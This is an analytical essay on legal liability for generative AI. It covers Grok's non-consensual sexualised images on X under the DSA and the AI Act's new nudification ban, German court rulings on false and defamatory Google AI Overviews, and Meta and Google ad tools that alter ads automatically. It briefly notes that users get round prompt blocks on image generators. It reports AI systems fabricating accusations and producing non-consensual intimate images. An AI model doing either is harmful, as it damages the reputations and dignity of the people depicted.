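Classification error is the bigger worry. A classifier that wrongly labelled one image in 200 as a sexualised child would flag about 100 images in a sample of 20,000 even if none showed one, so the estimate for children depends on how accurately people checked the flagged images. Software also can't determine from a picture how old a person is or whether she agreed to it, so both counts may include people who asked for a picture of themselves.

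Some later accounts overstate the data. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and its definition includes swimwear, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition.

CCDH also has a history with X's owner, Musk, who sued it in 2023 over a study of hate speech on the network. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times estimate does not depend on CCDH's work, and even a much lower figure would be very large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's images were probably milder than those videos, but they appeared on a mainstream social network where the victims' friends and colleagues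 could see them.

### The duty to assess risk before launch

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms such as X, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must identify the systemic risks that their design or use creates, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The risks include gender-based violence, harm to fundamental rights, and the spread of illegal content. Platforms of any size must remove illegal content once they know of it, but they do not have to monitor everything users post.

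An annual report alone would not cover a feature launched between two reports. Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that a very large platform must also assess the risks of new features before it introduces them. They think the flood of images makes it more than likely that X did no good-faith assessment of its picture editor, in clear violation of the DSA. This is plausible but not certain, since X might have assessed the editor and badly misjudged the danger.

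X's annual reports are stronger evidence. Vergnolle found that none of the three mentioned or assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the network. On the protection of minors, the reports dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to X, and overlooked children as the subjects of other people's pictures. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk.

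Vergnolle also cites internal documents, first reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is evidence against the idea that a company will use its control if it controls the model, the product and the platform. xAI did not have to wait for another company's documentation or negotiate for access to its logs, but it gained directly from the traffic that the pictures brought.

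### Whether Grok is part of X's service

The DSA requires X to assess its service and related systems, so X could lawfully leave Grok out of its reports only if the chatbot was neither. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, found that xAI offers Grok in three variants, and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a related system. Either way, X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

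The DSA's rules for platforms concern material that a service spreads to the public, so a platform could argue that a chatbot answering one person at a time falls outside its assessment. That argument fails for the Grok account, whose images appeared as public posts on X. It is stronger for a private conversation with Grok inside X, where nothing becomes public until the user posts it, although X chose to offer the chatbot to its users and makes the results easy to share. For the separate app and website, the argument is fairly good. Seck and Maier note that the DSA can deal with non-consensual deepfakes only when someone shares them on an online platform.

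X can therefore remove a function from the assessment by moving it to the separate Grok app. The January 2026 restrictions followed the same division between X and the app, but a person shown in an image has as much reason to object if a stranger makes it in the app and circulates it by private message.

Whether the platform must cover the chatbot in its DSA risk assessment also affects supervision under the AI Act, which starts from that assessment. If the platform may leave the chatbot out, the assessment contains nothing about it. The AI Office can still investigate Grok, but the European Parliament and Council specified that regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Having one supervisor for both the model and the platform therefore helps less than it seems to.

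### The ban that began on 2 December 2026

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not ban such systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the ban came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments and added it to its negotiating position in March 2026. Parliament was also pressing for a ban, and in June it adopted the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

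Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act now prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with a narrow exception for work such as criminal investigations and authorised testing. Both prohibitions apply to anyone who places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

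*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the wording of Article 5(1a), which divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider is in breach if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider is also in breach if both the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer is in breach only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

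A photographer who retouches portraits with a poorly protected image editor breaks no rule, but the editor's provider does. If the photographer uses the editor to digitally undress a client without her consent, both are in breach. If the editor has good safeguards and the photographer gets around them, only the photographer is in breach, unless the provider learns of the workaround and does nothing reasonable to stop it. This division is sensible because it makes the provider protect the product before sale and spares customers from testing what they are in no position to test.

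Grok's picture editor as it stood in early January 2026 would very likely have failed the test for providers. Millions of images had shown that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, and users could produce it with a single sentence of plain text. However, the ban does not apply retroactively to that month.

Whether a product passes the test depends on what counts as an adequate safeguard. The recitals to the amending regulation, which guide its interpretation, list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, limiting use, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. The measures must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider that keeps control of its system through a platform or web interface may also have to follow up cases of misuse.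 OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for a named person to appear naked (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), although users can get round those blocks as well.

A company such as xAI can take every measure on the list itself, but an independent integrator can't. The ban applies to AI systems, so the maker of a photo app built on someone else's image model is the provider that must have the safeguards. That provider can add filters, limit uses and close accounts, but only the model's developer can clean the training data or train the model to refuse. The recitals soften the requirement by limiting it to measures that are reasonable for the specific system. Still, an integrator's best protection may be to choose a model whose developer has already built in safeguards, which puts some market pressure on developers to do so.

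Companies do not yet know how strictly regulators will interpret these rules. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, comments on draft guidelines are open until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

The ban also leaves out much of what happened on X. It covers realistic depictions of genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts and the like, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. Seck and Maier wrote in March, when the law was still a proposal, that many of Grok's images of women in bikinis would not necessarily fall under it. The final text did not change this, so a provider could comply fully and still let users generate images of a colleague or classmate in a bikini.

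### Whether the existing law was enough

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new prohibition or only needed to enforce existing law. X already had a duty to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and child sexual abuse material was already illegal across the EU. On Vergnolle's account, the company had removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A company that neglects one clear duty may well neglect the next, so the Commission would first need to show that neglect has consequences.

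Supporters of the ban reply that the old law had a gap. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered the amendments through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers perceived a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban as an important step towards protecting victims, provided it spared legitimate uses.

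The reply is well supported for tools outside the large platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found 50 MEPs depicted in it or associated with it, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. Only eight had manipulated images live on the sites. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to the politician's portrait or biography. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. EU law also acts only after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the pictures, and sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

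The AI Act's earlier rules did not close the gap either. Seck and Maier explain that the code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models mentions such images as a relevant risk, but lets developers decide whether to assess and reduce it.

The table applies both laws to an image of a real woman who has not consented.

| Situation | DSA duty to assess and reduce risk | AI Act ban, for the system's provider |
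|---|---|---|
| Grok's account posts a nude image of her on X | Applies to X | Applies if safeguards are inadequate |
| Grok's account posts an image of her in a bikini | Applies to X | Probably does not apply |
| The Grok app makes a nude image that the user keeps | Doubtful | Applies if safeguards are inadequate |
| A small website sells nude images made from her photo | Does not apply | Applies |

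The critics are largely right about the pictures on X. The DSA already covered them, including the bikini pictures that the new ban probably misses, but there was no assessment before launch and no regulator who insisted on one. For the Grok app and the small websites, the ban does something the DSA could not.

The ban will add less if nobody enforces it. The AI Office supervises Grok in both forms, while independent nudification apps mostly fall to national authorities. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 MEPs warned in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcement. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), published by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, adds that banning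 a system does not remove material already in circulation.

### What X says about users

X responded to the scandal by placing responsibility on the users who typed the requests. A spokesperson told reporters in January that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. Later that month, the company declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI did not respond to the Times.

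This argument has some merit, since the users chose the victims and knew what they were asking for. But the comparison with an upload leaves out the company's part. Somebody who uploads a picture already has it, whereas here xAI's system made the picture and xAI's account published it. Suspending the user afterwards also does little for the woman in the photograph, who first has to find the picture and complain. One victim wrote to Grok on 5 January demanding that it delete a picture of her. A filter at xAI would have protected her and everyone else without their having to do anything.

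Holding users to account is mainly a matter for criminal law. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban on use will not normally cover an ordinary X user. Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026) explains that, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people in England and Wales commit an offence if they intentionally create or solicit an intimate image of someone who has not consented, without reasonably believing that the person has. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police there guidance on new offences aimed at those who make or supply the tools.

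An EU directive on violence against women will require all member states to criminalise deepfakes of this kind from 2027. But its wording covers people who produce such material and then make it accessible to the public, so it seems not to cover someone who makes a picture in the Grok app and keeps it.

### Where the cases stand

The Commission opened its DSA investigation of X over Grok in January 2026 and had not decided it by 3 December, when Vergnolle described American pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the law. The EU also imposed a precautionary measure on X over Grok, according to a headline in Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The €120 million fine mentioned in that title came from a separate DSA case, in which the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026. The DSA can therefore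 produce results against X, but that case is not evidence about chatbots.

Regulators also opened an investigation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. X runs its European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead supervisor under the GDPR. Unlike the DSA, the GDPR raises the question of whether a company may process a person's photograph in this way at all, and the answer does not depend on whether Grok is part of X's service.

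Britain, India and Malaysia were among the first countries to investigate. In Britain, X has faced both the regulator's inquiry and the new criminal offences. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, and the French judiciary has reported him to the American authorities.

American authorities began their own investigation in January, and xAI also faces civil claims. Plaintiffs accuse it of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, and an amended complaint alleges that it did not adopt "industry-standard guardrails". xAI can still contest both allegations. If a court takes up the second, it will have to compare Grok with what rival developers had already built, which is similar to the assessment of the state of the art now required under the AI Act.

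## Google's AI summaries in search: a court treats output as the company's own words

X could blame the people who asked Grok for pictures, but Google cannot easily do the same when its search engine displays a false accusation that nobody requested. Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a generative model writes in answer to a search. They appear above the ordinary results and link to web pages. Google develops the model and runs the search engine, so again there is no independent integrator. German courts have had to decide whether such a text is Google's own statement or only a new way of showing what other people have published.

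### The false overviews and the complaint

On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating a list of claims about two connected publishers, one of which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI overview that appeared on 20 January began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and paid content that customers never received, and advised readers on what to do. A similar text appeared six days later.

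The model had apparently mixed up the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and the main source for both overviews was a law firm's warning about someone else.

Getting a correction was slow. The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed and then included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

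Google told the court that it was only displaying other people's information. It argued that users could see this from the links, and knew that they could check the sources and should not trust AI-generated text blindly. Google said it therefore had to act only when somebody reported an obvious violation, and that the publishers' complaint had not shown one.

The court rejected most of this. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. The publishers had asked for an interim order, so the court did not decide on compensation or need to find that Google had been careless. The AI Act played little part, because it gives an injured company only the right to complain to a regulator.

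### Hosts and publishers

The law has long distinguished a company that carries other people's content from one that publishes its own. A host, which stores what others upload, is usually liable only if it learns of something illegal and leaves it up. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's note on the German rulings, explains that search engines have had similar protection, whereas a publisher is directly liable for its own words. Hosts get this protection because they cannot read everything or judge whether a stranger's claim is true, and because the injured person can usually sue whoever wrote it.

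Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on such reasons in 2018, when it ruled that a search engine has to act only when someone has reported a clear violation. It reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that their operators have no contact with whoever wrote the pages they list. In 2013 it had held search engines responsible in principle for their autocomplete suggestions, but normally only after being notified of a violation.

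LG München I found that these reasons do not fit an AI Overview. People can search the web without one. Google can check the text by comparing it with the pages it draws on, without contacting any author. Above all, the overviews contained claims that no linked page had made. The law firm's article was not about the publishers, so the publishers had no author to sue except Google. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publishers would have had no remedy for less obvious ones. This seems to me the strongest argument in the judgment, because the protection for hosts assumes that somebody else is responsible for the words.

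The court relied on press law to answer the argument that users can check the sources. A newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview is likewise self-contained, and it would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an overview appeared. Some of those users got a correct answer and didn't need to click, but the drop is consistent with the court's view that many people stop at the summary.

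The judgment is less strict in one respect than headlines suggest. The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice. It did require Google to examine a complaint properly once it receives one, even if the violation is not obvious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), another law firm's commentary, suggests that this may matter more to search engines than whose words the summaries are.

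Removal also works differently for generated text, because a host can delete a page but Google's system writes a new overview for each search. The court therefore did not accept that the danger had passed merely because the old text no longer appeared. To comply, Google has to stop its system from producing that kind of statement, however it is worded.

### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company wanted Google to stop using its brand names in AI-generated lists of cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed the claim, holding that a reasonably attentive user sees only a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content.

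SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible. The Berlin case depended on whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication, and the lists stayed close to the linked pages, whereas the Munich overviews contained invented claims. These differences explain the outcomes, but the courts also disagreed about who controls the text. The Munich court held that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that Google does not steer the content, which depends on what other people have published. Each is right about part of the process, since Google does not choose the sentences but did choose to have a model write them. The choice of system seems more relevant to a duty to prevent harm, because that is when someone can build in a check.

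A Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful. It dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a later ruling by the regional court in Aachen, reported in October, on AI Mode, a part of Google's search that answers questions in longer texts. On 28 August a colleague alerted a doctor to an answer that attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which involved another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. After a lawyer's letter in September also failed, he went to court and obtained an injunction.

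Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December, so the question remains open in Germany. Even so, people who can point to a clear falsehood and a record of complaints about it are in a fairly strong position.

### The dispute over Section 230

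In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects hosts. Under it, an online service does not count as the publisher of information supplied by "another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. Protection for AI-written text therefore depends largely on whether the company whose model wrote it at least partly created the text.

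On a plain reading of Section 230, Google helps create the text of its AI Overviews. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares them to a newspaper article, because the AI rewrites other people's words instead of passing them on. Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer's article in the Daily Journal, also argues that Section 230 does not protect generated text. Google's best reply is that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, as it said after the Munich ruling, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This reply has some force when an overview accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, since American courts have treated ordinary search results as other people's content, but very little when the model made the claim up.

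Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in state court in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the company noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued the company. Baughman describes the case as pending. The case is a useful test because Wolf River can point to lost contracts, which are easier to value than a damaged reputation. If Section 230 does not block the claim, Wolf River will probably still have to prove that Google was at fault, which the publishers in Munich did not have to do.

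Section 230 does not apply in Canada, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

### When the company did not build the model

Most businesses that publish AI-generated text have rented the model or bought a finished chatbot. The best-known case on a company's duty to its customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The correct rule, on another page of the airline's website, was that they could not, and the airline refused the refund. It then argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

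British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The amount is small, and the decision does not bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably not built on a general-purpose model like today's. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology or on who had supplied it. By the same logic, the shop in the kettle example would be responsible for the wrong returns period.

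The Munich reasoning is harder to apply to a company that rents its model, because the court relied partly on Google's control of the algorithms. Schneier gives the example of a restaurant review site that offers AI summaries. If the site rents its model and a summary invents a case of food poisoning, the site doesn't control the algorithms, but the court's other reasons still apply. The site chose to publish the summary, it can compare the text with the reviews, and the restaurant cannot sue a reviewer for something no reviewer wrote. The site would therefore probably be liable, which is sensible because it is the only company that has both the summary and the reviews.

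The model's developer would be harder to hold liable. German law also allows orders against anyone who knowingly contributes to a violation and has the legal power to prevent it, but a developer that serves thousands of websites may never have seen the review or the summary. Separate product liability rules would apply to a claim that the model is defective.

Schneier also argues that if businesses were responsible for what their staff write but not for what an AI writes, they would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software. This incentive would exist whether or not the business built the model.

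### Would companies withdraw useful features?

Grünecker objects that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could greatly expand liability and encourage companies to restrict too much. At the Munich hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it gave the court no evidence for this.

Events since the ruling give the objection little support. Three months later, Google was still offering AI Mode in Germany, where it displayed the false answer about the doctor. Google at first left that answer up after the complaint, which does not suggest that it removes too much. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that a US federal judge ruled for Google in lawsuits that the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media brought over web traffic lost to AI Overviews. This evidence is limited, however, because the Munich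 order covers two publishers and is under appeal, and a company of Google's size can afford many such cases. A small review site might drop its summaries instead.

Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them, which he calculates would mean 16,000 erroneous summaries every second at five trillion searches a year. He assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number must be lower, and most mistakes do not damage anyone's reputation. Google could also avoid much of the risk by withholding the overview when a search combines a name with an accusation. Users would still get the ordinary links, so they would lose some convenience but no information.

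The objection is more persuasive when the complaints are true. Some of the prohibited claims, such as demands for payment from customers who had already paid, may have come from reviews of the publishers. The court prohibited those too, because Google had put them in its own words and could not prove them. A search engine that must prove every bad review before summarising it may well leave such reviews out, which would help dishonest shops as well as honest ones. A summary that attributes the complaints to reviewers and links to their reviews might be safer, but the judgment does not settle whether that is enough.

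Companies also withdraw features without a court order. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that condensed several news notifications into one. A summary under the BBC's name had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January 2025 Apple paused the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. When it brought them back later that year, users had to opt in to news summaries and were warned that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

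Apple's correction was quicker and broader than anything the German courts ordered. It changed the default for everyone, whereas the Munich injunction protects two publishers and the Aachen injunction protects one doctor. But Apple was responding to a broadcaster that could publicise the mistake to a worldwide audience through its own reporters. The doctor in Aachen had only a letter, which Google declined to act on. For people in that position, a legal duty matters much more than a company's concern for its reputation.

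## Advertising tools: platforms add the model, advertisers answer for the ads

Google's false summaries appeared on its own results page, and the Munich court treated them as Google's words. In advertising, Google and Meta use similar models to write text and alter images for ads that appear under the advertiser's name. Each company develops models, builds them into its ad tools and runs the platform, much as xAI and X did with Grok. The advertiser, as the deployer, knows its products far better than the platform does but may not know that the platform has changed its ad.

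### What the tools change, and which are on by default

Suppose the kettle shop uploads a photograph and one line of text for an ad on Instagram. Meta's Advantage+ creative, which changes ads automatically, can extend the photograph beyond its edges, put the kettle in front of a generated background, add stickers and translate the text. For a video ad in English, it can add a Spanish voiceover that sounds like the original speaker.

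Meta can also write new versions of an ad's text based on the advertiser's original line, its earlier ads and its business page, according to *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*. Meta's example texts for a television ad range from "cool LED TV at cheap price" to "an unbeatable price". "Cheap" is vague, but a competitor or regulator could ask a shop that advertises "an unbeatable price" to prove that nobody sells the television for less.

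Google's closest equivalent is Performance Max, a campaign type that runs across Google's advertising space. According to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*, the system writes headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's website and shows them when it predicts they will outperform the advertiser's own. Basing the text on the website should reduce made-up claims, though an outdated page will still produce an outdated ad.

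The table sets out the defaults, using the companies' help pages and, for Meta's Ads Manager, advertisers' accounts.

| Function | Default | How the advertiser turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: changes to ads bought in Ads Manager, its own website for advertisers | Many are on, according to agencies | Switches on each ad, plus settings for the whole account |
| Meta: the same changes when other software creates the ad | Off, except for fitting images to different spaces | Leave them out or mark them as opted out |
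| Meta: discounts found on the advertiser's website | Can appear even if promotions were off in the ad that the advertiser copied | A setting in Commerce Manager, a separate tool |
| Google Performance Max: text | On | A checkbox in the campaign settings |
| Google Performance Max: video | Google makes one if the advertiser uploads none | Upload a video |
| Google Performance Max with a product feed: additions such as content made by Google's AI | On | Ask Google, which typically takes three to five business days |
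| Google Search campaigns: text | Off until the advertiser turns on AI Max, a bundle of AI features | The campaign settings |

In Meta's developer guide, *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, the advertiser opts into nearly every function. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), however, Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing says that a number of the functions apply unless her team opts out, and that Meta later enabled some of them on ads launched before the functions existed. Both accounts can be true, because the guide covers only ads that software creates through Meta's developer interface. A small shop is more likely to use Ads Manager.

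Turning everything off in Meta's ad tools takes more than one click. Privyr's *everything you need to know about meta advantage creative features*, a software vendor's guide, recommends checking the relevant section of every ad before publishing. Jon Loomer's *4 Reasons Advantage+ Creative is On*, written in 2024, lists settings elsewhere in the account, including one that lets Meta test changes on up to 5% of the account's ad impressions. Several agencies reported a bug that switched AI settings back on.

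Google's main switch is easier to find, but automatic text is becoming the default in more campaigns. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* states that turning on AI Max also turns on automatic text. *Google clarifies how AI writes Performance Max text customization copy* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Google planned to start automatically moving Search campaigns that already used the older version of this function to AI Max in September 2026.

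### Mistakes, and what the advertiser could see beforehand

The outdoor retailer REI drew ridicule in 2026 for an Instagram ad that showed a bicycle with two handlebars. REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI feature. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* summarises Business Insider interviews with eight advertisers and agency executives, all of whom said they routinely fix problems caused by Meta's AI. One marketer found garbled text and warped products in a campaign she had photographed herself, and was still waiting for a refund weeks later.

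Customers are less likely to notice a wrong price or a missing condition than a bicycle with two handlebars. Bram Van der Hallen, a marketing adviser, discovered that Meta could copy discounts from a shop's website into its ads even when the shop had turned promotions off in the original ad (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*). If the kettle shop's website offered 20% off to newsletter subscribers, an ad might offer it to everyone. Ori Gold of the agency Bench Media told Gray that more common problems include a crop that hides a disclaimer and new text that changes the meaning of an offer. Gold sees these often enough that his staff now routinely check for them.

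Nobody has published an error rate, and these accounts come mostly from agencies, which earn money from the work that Meta is automating. Meta says that millions of advertisers find value in the tools. In one test by Harangi's agency, an ad with an AI-made background led to five purchases in a month and the original led to none, but the AI version received twice the spending. Even if the two ads were equally effective for the money, the AI version would get all five purchases about one time in eight.

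Advertisers who use Meta's developer interface get a reasonable chance to review ads with AI-generated features before they run. These ads must start out paused, and the advertiser can request previews before activating them. But the previews are incomplete. For a translated voiceover, Meta shows only the first six seconds and generates the rest after publication, and the advertiser can't edit the result. For generated backgrounds, the advertiser may see a stock example if the real one isn't ready.

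Checking Google's automatic text before publication would not be enough, because Google reviews and refreshes it at least every 48 hours. An ad that was accurate on Monday may have a different headline by Thursday. Advertisers can find the generated texts in their campaign reports and delete them, but Google's help page describes no step for approving them before they run. A large agency can assign someone to read the reports, but the owner of a small shop probably won't read them.

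### Who answers for the change

A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing the AI's output. In its guide for developers, Meta gives no warranty that generated text or images are accurate. Google's standard advertising terms have long made customers responsible for ad content, including content generated on their behalf.

In October 2026 Meta announced stricter terms. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new section on AI features would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever those features created or changed, even when Meta itself had turned them on. The earlier terms also held advertisers responsible, but described the AI tools as something they "may choose to use", so a retailer in REI's position could argue that it had not chosen to use them. The new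 section would have removed that argument, and the retailer could have refused the terms only by no longer using Meta's products for business.

The new terms are not in force, for reasons that had little to do with AI-edited ads. Publishers and advertisers had complained to competition authorities in the EU and Britain that the same update would give Meta an unlimited right to use their content for its AI services, which Meta disputes. Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*), then postponed it indefinitely. Britain's CMA has opened an investigation into the terms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*). The section on AI features could return, since Meta said it was "pausing the changes" (quoted in Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*).

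Whatever the platform's terms say, a customer misled by a false discount can still complain about the shop. Who made the ad partly determines what the customer or a regulator can demand of the platform. In *Google France* (2010), the EU Court of Justice held that a search engine could have a host's protection from liability for the ads it displayed only if its role was neutral, and that its part in drafting an ad's text was relevant to whether it was neutral. A platform that writes the headline itself, without being asked, has a weak claim to neutrality, much weaker than if it only displayed an ad that somebody else made.

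### Scam ads made elsewhere

The scam ads on Facebook and Instagram raise the opposite problem, because the advertiser knows what the ad contains and the platform has to find out. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect users from such ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads with billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

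The Commission's case concerns the duty to assess and reduce risks, the same duty X appears to have neglected with Grok. The Commission does not allege that the scammers made their ads with Meta's tools. It found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the scams were, or tactics such as the impersonations, although the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. It also found that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

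Meta could comply in several ways, and the Commission's suggestions include the following:

- verifying advertisers, so that Meta knows who is behind each ad
- letting users report large numbers of suspected scam ads easily
- basing its risk assessments on the best evidence about scammers' tactics
- exchanging warning signs with trusted outsiders, including banks
- training human reviewers to recognise scams and giving them enough resources
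- detecting scam ads before and after they appear

Advertiser verification matters most for the division of duties. A rule that the advertiser answers for the ad works tolerably well for REI, which has an address and a reputation, but it doesn't help a pensioner who has sent money to an advertiser using a false name. If the platform doesn't know who its advertisers are, in practice nobody is held responsible. Verification would not stop every scam, since criminals can take over a genuine business's account or set up a front company, so Meta would still have to check the ads. It would also take honest small advertisers some time and paperwork.

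Meta firmly rejected the findings, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission could still change its view. If the findings stand, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's advertising business brought in about $196 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be close to $12 billion. The Commission's largest DSA fine so far is the €200 million it imposed on the shopping platform Temu in May 2026.

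### Online tracking as an earlier example

Before generative AI, platforms already gave small firms free or cheap tools, and the firms bore some of the legal duties that came with using them. The German clothing retailer Fashion ID put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that the retailer was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had embedded the button and benefited from it. The retailer therefore had to inform visitors and, where the law required it, obtain their consent. It was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

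Five years later the court ruled on IAB Europe, an online advertising industry association further up the chain. It had written a standard for recording which kinds of tracking a visitor had accepted, and the Belgian data protection authority fined it €250,000. IAB Europe objected that it only set the rules and did not handle the data. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the court held that an organisation can be jointly responsible if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps decide why and how it happens, even without access to the data. The organisation does not automatically share responsibility for what others later do with the recorded preferences.

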